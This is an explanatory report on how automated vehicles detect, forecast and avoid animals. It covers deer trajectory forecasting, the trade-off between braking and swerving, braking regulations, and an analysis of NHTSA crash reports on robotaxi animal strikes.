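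The forecaster also has to allow for the truck's own movement, which can make a standing deer appear to move away from the road and a deer on a collision course appear still. Suppose a deer is standing 3 m to the right of a lane 3.5 m wide, or 4.75 m to the right of a camera in the middle of the lane. With a camera like Ford's, which spreads 640 pixels over 50°, the deer appears 33 pixels to the right of centre when it is 100 m away. If the truck is travelling at 90 km/h, the deer is 75 m away after one second and appears 43 pixels to the right, and after three seconds it appears 130 pixels to the right. If the deer instead walks towards the road at 1.2 m/s, it stays at 33 pixels until the truck hits it.

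To correct for this, Rahimpour and colleagues used a program to work out the camera's movement from the images and gave the forecaster a prediction of where the truck would go next. A self-driving car could do this more accurately because it has wheel sensors and has already planned its path.

*Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an earlier system with a simpler rule, which gives a warning when an animal is close to the lane and moving towards it in successive images. A rule like this needs to allow for the car's movement, and it can't warn of a deer that is standing still.

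### How good the Ford forecasts are

Rahimpour and colleagues compared their forecaster with a simple network that used only the deer's past positions. They also tested the full system with one part removed at a time. The table gives the errors for one-second forecasts.

| Version | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Past positions only | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Full system without pixel movement | 0.30 | 0.42 |
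| Full system without camera movement | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Full system without the whole scene | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Full system | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The full system reduced the average displacement error (ADE) by 69% and the final displacement error (FDE) by 74%. Pixel movement helped most, perhaps because a deer's body starts to move before its position changes much.

The paper reports these errors in a normalized unit, not in metres, and doesn't define the unit. If one unit were the width of the image, an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.13 would be 83 pixels, or about 6 m for a deer 50 m away, and the forecast would be useless. With a smaller unit, the forecast could be very good. Even an error in pixels would be hard to interpret, because ten pixels cover 0.7 m at a distance of 50 m and 1.5 m at 100 m. The results therefore show that the full system is better than the simple network, but not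 that it is accurate enough to decide when to brake.

The simple network is also a weak comparison. Many of the deer were probably standing still, and a forecaster that always predicted no movement might have done well on them. The researchers don't report a score for such a forecaster, or separate errors for standing and running deer. They show one case in which a distant, partly hidden deer jumped and the system predicted roughly the right direction, but one example is little evidence of how often it succeeds.

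Longer forecasts were much worse. The ADE rose from 0.13 at one second to 0.31 at two and 0.41 at four, and the FDE rose from 0.18 to 0.36 and 0.52. The four-second ADE is almost the same as the simple network's at one second. The two-second forecast was probably less accurate than the one-second forecast from the start. If its error had averaged 0.13 over the first second, it would have had to average 0.49 over the next to produce 0.31 overall, but the error at the end was only 0.36.

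The time needed to watch the deer also limits prediction. A car at 90 km/h travels 50 m during the two seconds of observation and then needs about 70 m to stop, so the camera would have to detect the deer from at least 120 m. At that distance, a deer standing side-on is only about nine pixels long in the image.

All the recordings come from one state, and the system has no published results for other animals. Rahimpour and colleagues themselves argue that ADE and FDE don't represent a forecaster's real performance and that the field needs measures closer to the task. A useful measure would be how often, and how early, the system correctly predicts that a deer will enter the lane.

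There seems to be no published follow-up from 2025 or 2026. Ford's dataset and results are still the best starting point, but the dataset is small, the work is three years old, and forecasting networks for ordinary traffic have advanced a good deal since.

### A deer standing 3 m from the lane

The simplest forecast assumes that an object will keep its current velocity. If a deer is standing 3 m from the lane, this method predicts that it will stay there, so the planner finds no conflict and the car continues at 90 km/h.

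Now suppose that the deer bolts towards the road with an assumed acceleration of 5 m/s². It covers a distance x from rest in √(2x/5) seconds, so it reaches the lane in √(6/5), or 1.1 seconds. The car travels 27 m in that time. If the car was closer than 27 m when the deer started, it gets past before the deer reaches the lane. If it was between 27 m and about 45 m away, the deer is in the lane when the car arrives. If it was farther away, the deer has time to clear the lane, unless it stops halfway.

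Raising the deer's acceleration from 3 to 8 m/s² would shorten its time to reach the lane by only half a second, from 1.4 to 0.9 seconds.

A constant-velocity forecaster updates its prediction with each new measurement, so it corrects itself once the deer starts to move. The table assumes perfect measurements of the deer's speed.

| Time since the deer started | Distance to lane | Speed | Predicted time to lane | True time to lane |
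|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 m | 0 m/s | Never | 1.1 s |
| 0.2 s | 2.9 m | 1 m/s | 2.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 0.4 s | 2.6 m | 2 m/s | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |
| 0.6 s | 2.1 m | 3 m/s | 0.7 s | 0.5 s |
| 0.8 s | 1.4 m | 4 m/s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |

By the time the prediction is roughly right, the car has travelled another 15 m and the deer is half a second from the lane. With real measurements, the correction would take longer. Better tracking can save a few tenths of a second, but it can't produce a warning before the deer moves.

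### Every place the deer could reach

At the opposite extreme, a reachable set contains every position an object could physically reach in a given time. For a standing deer that can accelerate at 5 m/s² in any direction, up to a top speed of 10 m/s, the set is a circle whose radius grows from 2.5 m after one second to 10 m after two and 30 m after four.

If the assumed limits on the deer's acceleration and speed are right, a car that stays out of the reachable set (all the places the deer could get to in a given time) can't hit the deer. This guarantee is much stronger than a trained network can provide, and it doesn't require recordings of deer crossing roads.

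A car that allows for a deer bolting into its lane has to be very cautious. At 90 km/h it covers 100 m in four seconds, which is enough time for any deer within 30 m of the lane to reach it. The car can wait to see what the deer does before braking, but if the deer bolts, it must always be able either to stop before reaching the deer or to get past before the deer reaches the lane. Its stopping distance therefore can't be longer than the distance it covers while the deer runs to the lane.

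If the deer needs t seconds to reach the lane, and the car's brakes act after half a second and slow it at 7 m/s², the car's stopping distance is 0.5v + v²/14. This must be no more than vt, the distance the car would cover in t seconds without braking, so the highest safe speed is v = 14(t − 0.5), in metres per second.

| Deer's distance from lane | Time to reach lane | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
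| 1 m | 0.6 s | 7 km/h |
| 3 m | 1.1 s | 30 km/h |
| 5 m | 1.4 s | 46 km/h |
| 10 m | 2.0 s | 76 km/h |
| 15 m | 2.5 s | 101 km/h |

A car following this rule would slow to 30 km/h for the deer in the example and to below 90 km/h for any deer within about 13 m of the lane. Most of those deer would never have entered the road, and braking for them carries risks. The rule also applies only to animals the sensors have detected.

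Engineers can shrink a vehicle's reachable set, the set of positions it could reach, by assuming that its driver will obey at least some traffic rules, such as staying on the correct side of the road. Deer do not follow traffic rules, so engineers need another basis for ruling out positions.

### Narrowing the possibilities

One option is to set separate limits for each kind of animal. A moose, a dog and a kangaroo differ in how fast they can accelerate, turn and run, so a single set of limits would be too cautious for some and not cautious enough for others. These limits have to come from measurements of animals making a sudden escape, and they can't be averages, because the guarantee would fail for animals faster than average.

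Pose could narrow the set further. A deer facing away from the road has to turn before it can run across. If turning takes half a second, the deer 3 m from the lane needs 1.6 seconds instead of 1.1, and the highest safe speed rises from 30 to 55 km/h. Rahimpour and colleagues note that researchers have used the direction of a pedestrian's head and body to predict whether the person will cross. A raised head or tensed legs might similarly show that a deer is about to run, but researchers would need recordings of many deer to establish how reliable these signs are.

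Pose is hard to use at a distance. A side-on deer 100 m away is about ten pixels long in Ford's thermal images, too few to show which way its head is pointing. A sharper visible-light camera would do better in daylight. Grass also hid the deer's legs in most of Ford's recordings.

A forecaster could also keep the whole reachable set but assign a probability to each part of it. For the deer in the example, it might give an 80% chance of staying on the verge, a 10% chance of running for the trees and a 10% chance of entering the lane, which the deer could reach in 1.1 seconds at the earliest. The planner could then slow the car somewhat for a small chance of a crossing and brake hard for a large one. The probabilities would have to vary by location, and the chance of a crossing should rise when another deer in the group has just run across.

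This is probably the most promising approach, because it keeps the unlikely but dangerous path without treating it as certain, but it needs the most data. If 10% of encounters end in a crossing, a developer needs about 1,000 encounters to get 100 crossings, and more to learn how crossings depend on pose, cover and group size.

The car's own actions also complicate the forecast, because deer often run in response to an approaching car. Abdel Madjid and colleagues list forecasts that depend on the car's planned path as an active area of research. The planner could use such forecasts to compare what a deer would probably do if the car braked early or kept its speed. Rahimpour and colleagues were working on a network that models how deer and vehicles affect each other, but their published system treats the truck's movement only as something to correct for. To train such a forecaster, developers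 would need recordings of deer responding to cars that braked early and to cars that didn't. Developers can't get these from the Ohio and South Carolina experiments, because neither tested early braking.

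## Deciding whether to brake or swerve

The planning software must choose an action based on the forecaster's probabilities, such as a 10% chance that a deer will enter the lane. The basic rule is to brake when the probability of a collision (p) multiplied by the harm that braking would prevent (C) exceeds the harm done by braking unnecessarily (B). This means the car should brake when p × C > B, or p > B/C.

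Suppose, using invented numbers, that hard braking causes 1 unit of harm through discomfort, delay and the risk of a rear-end crash, and prevents 100 units if the car would otherwise hit the deer. Hard braking is then justified when the chance of a collision is above 1%, and a deer with a 10% chance of stepping in front of the car is far above that threshold. Gentle braking might cause 0.1 units of harm and prevent 50, which lowers the threshold to 0.2%, so the car can brake gently on weaker evidence.

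An end-to-end model has no such formula in its code, but it learns a similar trade-off from the drivers in its training recordings.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car passes a million roadside objects, of which 100 are animals about to step in front of it. The software raises an alarm for 95% of those animals and, by mistake, for 0.1% of the other objects. Even this good detector produces about 1,000 false alarms and only 95 true ones.

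The table shows how the decision changes where animals are ten times rarer, and what happens if a second sensor then confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true | Brake hard at a 1% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 animals per million objects | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | Yes |
| 10 animals per million objects | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | No |
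| 10 animals, with a second sensor | 8.6 | 50 | 15% | Yes |

In the first row, the car should brake hard even though 91% of its alarms are false, because a needless stop does much less harm than a collision. In the second row, an alarm from the same detector doesn't justify a hard stop. Software that ignores how common animals are will therefore brake too often in central Phoenix or too rarely in rural Michigan.

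### Stopping distance and speed

A car travelling at 90 km/h needs 45 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². Including reaction time, an automated system that takes 0.5 seconds to apply the brakes needs 57 m, and a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs 82 m.

The median flight distance in the Ohio experiment, 69 m, is between the two stopping distances. If a deer runs into the lane when the car is 69 m away and stays there, the automated car stops 12 m short of it, but the human driver hits it at 49 km/h. However, half the Ohio deer fled when the vehicle was closer than 69 m or didn't flee at all.

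Slowing down before a deer enters the lane helps a lot. The last two columns below give the speed at impact if the deer steps out 40 m ahead and stops in the lane.

| Speed | Stopping distance, 0.5 s delay | Stopping distance, 1.5 s delay | Impact speed, 0.5 s delay | Impact speed, 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 57 m | 82 m | 56 km/h | 87 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 46 m | 69 m | 34 km/h | 72 km/h |
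| 70 km/h | 37 m | 56 m | No impact | 54 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 45 m | No impact | 30 km/h |

Slowing from 90 to 70 km/h lets the automated car avoid what would otherwise be a serious collision. Driving the last 300 m before the deer at 70 km/h adds less than four seconds to the journey.

The half-second delay is an assumption that proposed US brake tests wouldn't check. In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, proposed new brake standards for automated vehicles. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, stopping distance would be measured from when the software sends the electronic braking command, which would leave out the time the software takes to detect the deer and decide to brake.

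### Why AAA advises against swerving

If the car can't stop in time, it could steer around the deer, but AAA and its research foundation advise drivers against this. In *AAA* (2026), Mathews reports that the association advises drivers to brake firmly and stay in their lane, because a driver who leaves the road may hit a tree, guardrail, utility pole or other vehicle. Swerving can also confuse the animal about which way to run, according to FOX 5 DC's *AAA urges drivers to stay vigilant during deer-mating season*.

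The AAA Foundation's figures on deaths support the advice. Among people killed in cars and light trucks in animal-related crashes, the most harmful event was hitting a fixed object in 33% of cases and rolling over in 28%, La Opinión reports. Potter reports that in AAA Northeast's analysis of New Jersey crashes, 4.5% of direct deer strikes caused injuries, compared with 27% of crashes in which a driver swerved and hit another vehicle or a fixed object.

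The New Jersey comparison makes swerving look worse than it is, because it leaves out drivers who swerved and hit nothing. If those drivers were all unhurt, and staying in the lane always meant hitting the deer, swerving would cause fewer injuries than staying in the lane as long as fewer than one swerve in six ended in a crash. Nobody knows what share of swerves end in a crash, because drivers don't report the ones where they hit nothing.

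A self-driving car might also swerve more safely than a person, because it can check whether the next lane is empty. Moving 2 m sideways and straightening up takes about 1.3 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². At 90 km/h, the car covers 32 m in that time, compared with 45 m for a full stop, so it could steer around some deer that it would hit if it only braked. But the deer may run in the direction the car swerves, and hard cornering leaves the tyres less grip for braking. If the swerve fails, the car hits the deer at close to full speed. The car should probably brake in its lane by default and swerve only when there is clearly room.

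AAA representatives differ on how hard to brake. Robert Sinclair of AAA Northeast told News 12 (Croce, 2025) that drivers should brake gently and hit the animal, because anything else is likely to cause a more serious crash. AAA in Michigan and the Michigan State Police recommend braking firmly, according to CBS News. The better choice depends partly on the traffic behind, which a driver watching a deer may not have time to check.

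### What needless braking costs

Hard braking can injure people even without a collision. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarizes workplace-injury records that the news site TechCrunch obtained from the US safety agency OSHA. The records show dozens of injuries in 2025 to test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there, was the most common cause, and the resulting injuries included sprains and whiplash. Engadget also cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that automated vehicles often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the roadside. A planner that reacts to every possible deer beside the road would have the same problem.

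The OSHA records are incomplete and omit the number of needless stops, so they can't show how risky each stop is. Test drivers also spend whole shifts in these cars, so they experience far more stops than passengers do.

Trucks have similar trouble with automatic braking. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes an investigation that began in 2023, after 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks had braked with no obstacle in the road. Some stopped completely in a travel lane.

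The main danger hard braking poses to other people is a rear-end crash. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports about 2.19 million rear-end crashes in the US in 2019, of which 595,000 (27%) caused injuries. That injury rate is six times the rate for direct deer strikes in New Jersey. On these figures, if hard braking has a 10% chance of preventing a deer strike, it causes more injuries than it prevents once the chance of a rear-end crash exceeds 1.7%. The comparison is rough because the rear-end figures cover all roads and speeds, and because it counts minor and severe injuries equally.

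Gentle braking greatly reduces this risk. Suppose another car is following 25 m behind at 90 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the self-driving car also brakes at 7 m/s², the other car hits it at a relative speed of 38 km/h. If the self-driving car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap never falls below 19 m.

Braking at 3 m/s² can still be enough if the car starts early. A car that detects a deer from 100 m and begins to brake half a second later will have slowed from 90 to 36 km/h when it reaches the deer. On an empty road, slowing unnecessarily does little more than delay the car by a few seconds. The risk from braking depends on the traffic behind, so a car with rear-facing sensors can raise or lower its braking threshold to match.

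### Moose, deer, cats and ducks

The harm from a collision depends on the animal. An 1,800 kg car that hits a 70 kg deer at 90 km/h and carries it along loses only about 3 km/h. It would lose about 16 km/h hitting a 400 kg moose and 0.2 km/h hitting a 4 kg cat. The jolt is therefore a small danger with a deer and almost none with a cat or duck. A moose is dangerous mainly because its body can come through the windscreen.

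Potter notes that AAA's guidance against swerving is for deer-sized animals and doesn't automatically apply to moose, elk or bison. Hitting one of those can be so dangerous that leaving the lane may be the better choice.

People usually survive deer strikes, but repairs are expensive. The average repair in New Jersey cost almost $6,000, according to a 2023 estimate in New Jersey 101.5's *Deer crashes hit a record in NJ*. Michigan's deer crashes in 2025 caused 1,724 injuries and 13 deaths, according to Mathews, or about one death per 4,500 crashes. The US transport department values a life saved at $11.6 million, so those deaths average about $2,600 per crash. Repairs therefore add more to the average cost of a crash than deaths do, before counting injuries or the deer.

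Hitting a deer can also hurt other road users. New Jersey 101.5 reports that in October 2026 a car in Galloway, New Jersey, struck a deer and threw it into another car's windscreen, killing the other driver.

Small animals are sometimes involved in fatal crashes too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) cites a review of 147 fatal animal crashes in nine states from 2000 to 2002, which found that 77% of the animals were deer and the rest included dogs, cats and opossums. Crashes involving an animal as small as a cat probably kill people mostly because a driver swerves or a motorcyclist falls. A self-driving car that brakes in its lane avoids most of that danger.

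The planner also has to allow for mistakes in classification. If a small shape on the road has a 99% chance of being a cat and a 1% chance of being a crawling child, the planner should treat it as a child. Giving cats a low weight is safe for people only if the chance that the detected "cat" is a person is negligible.

### How much an animal's life should count

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The seventh rule gives human life top priority when danger is unavoidable. It requires developers to program cars to accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.

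Most people would agree that a car shouldn't swerve into a cyclist to save a dog, but giving human safety absolute priority is hard when the risks are small. Almost any braking carries some chance of injuring a person, so a car that followed this rule strictly might never brake for a duck, even on an empty road. In practice, developers have to give injuries to people a very high but finite weight.

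The rule covers only conflicts between people and animals, so it still allows small animals' lives to count when there is no conflict, which is often the case. If nobody is behind the car and slowing for a hedgehog delays the trip by three seconds, the only question is whether the hedgehog's life is worth the delay. If animals can suffer, their deaths matter for their own sake, and a cat's death also harms the people who live with it.

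Existing laws don't rank animals consistently by their capacity to suffer. Germany's commission grouped animals with property, although the country's constitution has protected animals since 2002. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 requires drivers to stop after injuring a dog, horse, sheep or other listed farm animal, but not after injuring a cat or deer.

A company's decision about how much weight to give small animals matters more than one driver's, because it applies to every car the company runs. A company that sets the weight at zero will also have less reason to collect images of small animals or improve their detection. The best argument for a low weight is that sensors detect small animals poorly, so a car that braked hard for every possible hedgehog would mostly brake for leaves and plastic bags. That is a good reason not to brake hard, but the car could still slow gently when the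 road behind is clear.

### Which braking rules and tests cover animals

As of late 2026, neither the US federal rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB) nor the main European consumer tests require cars to brake for animals. The US rule, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, defines AEB as a system that responds to vehicles, objects and road users, which could include a deer. But the rule's performance requirements cover only vehicles ahead and pedestrians, and NHTSA says it needs more research before proposing to expand them.

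NHTSA requires cars to brake for pedestrians only at speeds up to 73 km/h (45 mph), and Potter reports that most animal crashes happen on roads with limits of 45 mph or higher. A car that treated every deer as a pedestrian could therefore comply with the rule without braking for most deer.

Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply with the rule, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The extension is still only a proposal, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) makes clear, although Land Line describes it as settled. NHTSA's tests of 2025 models found that AEB struggled at high speeds and in low light, conditions in which many deer crashes happen.

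Carmakers' trade group sued in 2025 to block NHTSA's rule and argues that it would make cars brake erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The rule includes two track tests that check whether a car brakes when there is no danger, but passing them doesn't show how often the car will brake for a bush at night.

Euro NCAP rates new cars in Europe. The test dummies and targets listed in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) represent cars, adult and child pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but no animals.

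The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates how well cars brake for pedestrians. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Auto Futures' *Cars ‘n’ Wildlife* reported that some carmakers said their pedestrian systems also detected animals, but that IIHS hadn't tested this. It doesn't seem to have introduced an animal test since. IIHS's *Dip in deer strikes poses a mystery for insurers* suggests that newer automatic emergency braking (AEB) may prevent some animal strikes. However, only about 23% of US vehicles had any form of front AEB in 2022, probably too few to noticeably affect claims.

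Carmakers can add animal detection voluntarily, as Volvo has, but without a standard test, buyers have to rely on each company's description of how well it works.

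## What crash reports from automated vehicles show

No standard test covers animals, so the best public evidence of how self-driving cars handle them comes from crash reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current crash-reporting rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. They are stricter for automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, than for Level 2 systems. Level 2 systems, such as Full Self-Driving in customers' Teslas, steer and control speed but need an attentive driver.

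| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an open airbag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs a tow | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage | Monthly report, with some exceptions up to $1,000 | No report |

The $1,000 damage threshold that NHTSA added in 2025 exempts few animal strikes from reporting. A company must still report damage below that amount if its car was the only vehicle in the crash, such as when a robotaxi dents its bumper hitting a dog on an empty street.

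The definitions leave a bigger gap. A crash means an impact with "another road user" or with property, if it causes damage, injury or death, and only people count as vulnerable road users. A pet is legally property but a wild duck isn't, so if a car runs over a duck and isn't damaged, the company could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

The rules also leave out most deer strikes by Level 2 cars. If a deer does $6,000 of damage but no airbag opens and nobody goes to hospital, the carmaker doesn't have to report it. Millions of cars have Level 2 systems, and many presumably drive where deer live, so the rules exclude what could be the largest source of deer crash reports. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, carmakers may not know about a crash unless the owner tells them.

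The 2025 version also ended most duplicate reports. For example, when a Waymo car hit a cat in Phoenix in April 2022, both Waymo and Transdev Alternative Services reported it. In *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports objected that the new version dropped some useful reports and did little about crashes that companies fail to report.

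### How many animals are in the reports

NHTSA's analysis doesn't separate animals from people. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 and groups 21 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles under "Pedestrian / Animal".

Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, part of a website that tracks robotaxi fleets, reproduces 2,686 individual crash reports. The table counts those in which a vehicle struck an animal, excluding birds and duplicate reports. The counts are minimums because the site includes only crashes it can match to vehicles it tracks.

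| Year | Waymo | Tesla | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 0 | A cat and a dog |
| 2023 | 1 | 0 | A dog |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 | Two dogs, probably a cat, and an unnamed animal |
| 2025 | 7 | 1 | Two cats, two dogs and four unnamed domestic animals |
| 2026, to June | 4 | 0 | A deer, a raccoon, a dog and an unnamed domestic animal |

Waymo's total to the end of 2025 is 14 crashes. The No Kill Advocacy Center's post *Waymo hits a dog* also reports at least 14 collisions, and five deaths, since mid-2021. The center is an animal-welfare group that wants a law requiring automated cars to brake for small animals. The Independent's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco* credits the same numbers to the San Francisco Chronicle, which used NHTSA's data. The two articles therefore probably repeat one count, which may not cover exactly the same 14 crashes as the first total.

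Waymo's fleet grew between 2022 and 2025, so the rise from two to seven doesn't mean that its cars got worse. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, so the reports alone aren't enough to calculate a rate per mile.

Thirteen of Waymo's 18 crashes happened between 8 p.m. and 5 a.m. If its cars drove equally at all hours, about seven would fall in that period. Animals may be more active then, or the cars may detect them less well. In at least seven of the 18 crashes, the animal came out from between, behind or in front of other vehicles. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11840* describes a typical case, in which a domestic animal emerged from behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street in Austin at 11:34 p.m.

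Only one of the 18 animals was definitely a deer.

### Animals hidden behind parked cars

The companies write the crash descriptions in these reports themselves. They face fines for untruthful reports, so these accounts are probably more reliable than their press statements. But the public versions contain no sensor logs, so nobody outside the company can check when the car detected the animal, what class it assigned or where it expected the animal to go.

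On 21 May 2023, a Waymo car with a test driver aboard killed a small dog in San Francisco. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-5762* (2023), the dog ran into the street in front of the car, whose recorded speed was 37 km/h. Guzman's *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’* (2023) reports the test driver's account that a parked vehicle had blocked the view of the dog.

Waymo told Guzman that its system had correctly identified the dog but could not avoid it. Waymo didn't say when the system identified the dog, and even a correct identification would have been almost useless if it came half a second before the impact.

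Waymo also reconstructed the crash in a simulation and compared its car with a model of a human driver who is always attentive and never tired. It concluded that the crash was unavoidable, which is plausible because a car at 37 km/h needs about 13 m to stop if the brakes act after half a second. At 25 km/h it would need only 7 m. If the simulation gave the model driver the same starting speed, it tested how well the car reacted but not whether the car should have been driving more slowly past parked vehicles.

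### A cat under a stopped car

KitKat, a shop cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District, died under a Waymo robotaxi in October 2025. Waymo said in a statement that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

The company's report to NHTSA gives a different impression. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-12070*, which fits the time and place of KitKat's death, describes a car that had stopped at the kerb at 11:40 p.m. to pick up passengers. As they got in, a cat walked from the pavement into the road and sat partly under the car's front right corner. A pedestrian then approached. The car's recorded speed was 8 km/h.

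Both accounts could be true if the cat moved farther under the car as the car set off. But a cat that sat down beside the wheel while passengers were boarding would have given the car much more time to react than one that darted out. If any sensor detected the cat as it walked up, the software should have remembered it and waited; otherwise, the problem was detection. Waymo's public accounts don't establish whether a sensor detected the cat.

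### Animals already in the lane

According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9569*, a Waymo car hit a dog that was lying motionless in its lane in Phoenix at 9:50 p.m. in December 2024. The car's recorded speed was 48 km/h.

"Stationary" was the right prediction, so forecasting can't have been the main problem. A car at that speed needs about 20 m to stop. At 25 m, the lidar in the earlier example gets 24 points from a standing cat, so it should get at least a few from a dog lying down. The software may have discarded those points as debris or part of the road, or the planner may have classified the object as low enough to drive over. A vehicle ahead could also have hidden the dog until the car was too close to stop.

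A collision with a dog in San Francisco in November 2025 may be a similar case. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13270*, the front right of a Waymo car hit a domestic animal "in the Waymo AV's lane of travel" at 8:17 p.m., at a recorded speed of 32 km/h. Most of the other reports describe the animal running or walking into the road, but this one doesn't explain how it got there. The car should have detected the dog if it had been standing in view, but may have had too little time to react if the dog had just run out.

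KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* reports a passenger's account from Reddit. He wrote that the car kept going after the impact and that he couldn't work out how to stop it. He wasn't sure that a human driver would have avoided the dog. San Francisco's animal-control agency told KTVU it had heard, but not confirmed, that the owners had the dog put down. Waymo said only that one of its vehicles had "made contact with a small, unleashed dog" and that it was dedicated to learning from the crash.

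There is even less evidence about a duck reportedly killed in Austin in spring 2026. A resident wrote on Facebook that he had seen a car operated by Avride, a self-driving company, run over the duck without slowing down, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Mueller residents upset after self-driving car runs over, kills duck*. He also claimed that the car had earlier failed to stop at a stop sign. In its statement, Avride neither confirmed nor disputed these details, but said it was reviewing the case, had stopped testing on certain streets and had given its safety staff more guidance. Avride's cars have cameras, radar and lidar, but without recorded data it is impossible to tell whether the sensors missed the duck or the software ignored it.

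Evidence about the Tesla that struck a deer in 2024 is similarly limited. The owner said Full Self-Driving was on, but there seems to be no public data from the car.

### Dogs that kept running

In three other crashes, the car responded to an animal but still hit it. In Los Angeles in May 2026, a domestic animal ran from the kerb at a junction in the early afternoon. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15002* (2026) states that the driverless Waymo car slowed to yield, but its front right side hit and injured the animal. The recorded speed was 45 km/h.

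A month later, a dog in San Francisco came out from between two parked cars late at night. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15403* (2026), the Waymo car slowed and moved left, but the dog kept crossing and hit the car's front right side. The dog's leash ended up under a tyre.

Tesla's report from Austin in September 2025 is very similar. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11787* (2026) describes a dog running into a junction from the right as a robotaxi approached. The robotaxi slowed and steered left, but the dog ran into its front right bumper and was pushed into the path of a van. The dog reappeared behind the van and ran away from the street, then turned and ran back towards it. This description became public only in March 2026, when Tesla filed a version without confidential parts.

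All three systems detected the animal and began to respond, so the crashes probably resulted from a wrong forecast, a poor choice of action or too little time. Both cars that steered went left, the direction each dog was running. Steering left helps if the dog stops or turns back, but if it keeps running, steering right to pass behind it would be better if there were room. The systems may have predicted that the dogs would stop, or parked cars and traffic may have left no space on the right.

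In all three cases, the animal hit the car on the side it was approaching from, so it had only just reached the car's path. A dog running at 5 m/s needs about half a second to cross the path of a car 2 m wide. If each car had slowed slightly earlier and arrived half a second later, it might have avoided the collision.

### A deer, a raccoon and driverless trucks

The one confirmed deer strike happened in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, at 1:03 a.m. in May 2026. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15249* (2026), a deer ran into the road from the right, and the front right side of a driverless Waymo car hit it at a recorded speed of 77 km/h. The car was carrying a passenger without a seat belt, but Waymo reported no injuries. The car needed a tow.

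Unlike several of Waymo's other reports, this one doesn't mention the car slowing, though it may still have braked. If the deer started 3 m from the lane and accelerated at 5 m/s², as in the earlier example, it would have reached the lane in 1.1 seconds. A car that began braking half a second after the deer moved could have slowed by only about 15 km/h by then. The most important missing fact is whether the car had detected the deer at the roadside before the deer ran.

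There is also little evidence from motorways. In January 2026, a Waymo car with a test driver aboard hit a raccoon on a Texas motorway at 3:02 a.m., with a recorded speed of 79 km/h. The car had slowed for the animal, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13663* (2026), but still had to be towed. Waymo also reported hitting an animal of unspecified species on a motorway in 2024, again with a test driver aboard.

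Driverless trucks should eventually provide better evidence, because they drive long distances on rural motorways at night. Their developers, including Aurora and Kodiak, must report crashes under the same order. Wiacek counted 37 crashes involving heavy vehicles, but he broke down only the light-vehicle crashes by type, so his count doesn't show whether any truck hit an animal. There seems to be no published count of animal strikes by driverless trucks in 2026, or of how often they brake for deer.

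### Crashes caused by braking for animals

The reports also include collisions with other vehicles after a car slowed or stopped because of an animal. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a Waymo car in Arizona that braked for a cat in May 2025, hit it and stopped. The cat ran away, but an SUV behind then collided with the car. In San Francisco that November, another Waymo car slowed for a flock of low-flying birds as it left a junction, and it and an SUV collided, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-12061*. A month later, a third Waymo car stopped in a junction after hitting a flying bird, and it and the car behind collided.

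These cases show that the cars sometimes brake for small animals, even birds, and risk being hit from behind when they do. They can't show whether braking was worth that risk, because companies don't report the times when a car slowed for an animal and nothing happened.

### Musk on pets at night

In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that the main problem Tesla was trying to solve for its robotaxis was how to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night. His example was black or grey kittens in the dark, according to Linternaute's *Elon Musk dit que Tesla travaille à empêcher les robotaxis de renverser* (2026). Dagens PS's *Koppla husdjuren* gives the example in Swedish as grey kittens on grey asphalt. A year earlier, after KitKat's death, Musk had written that "many pets will be saved by autonomy".

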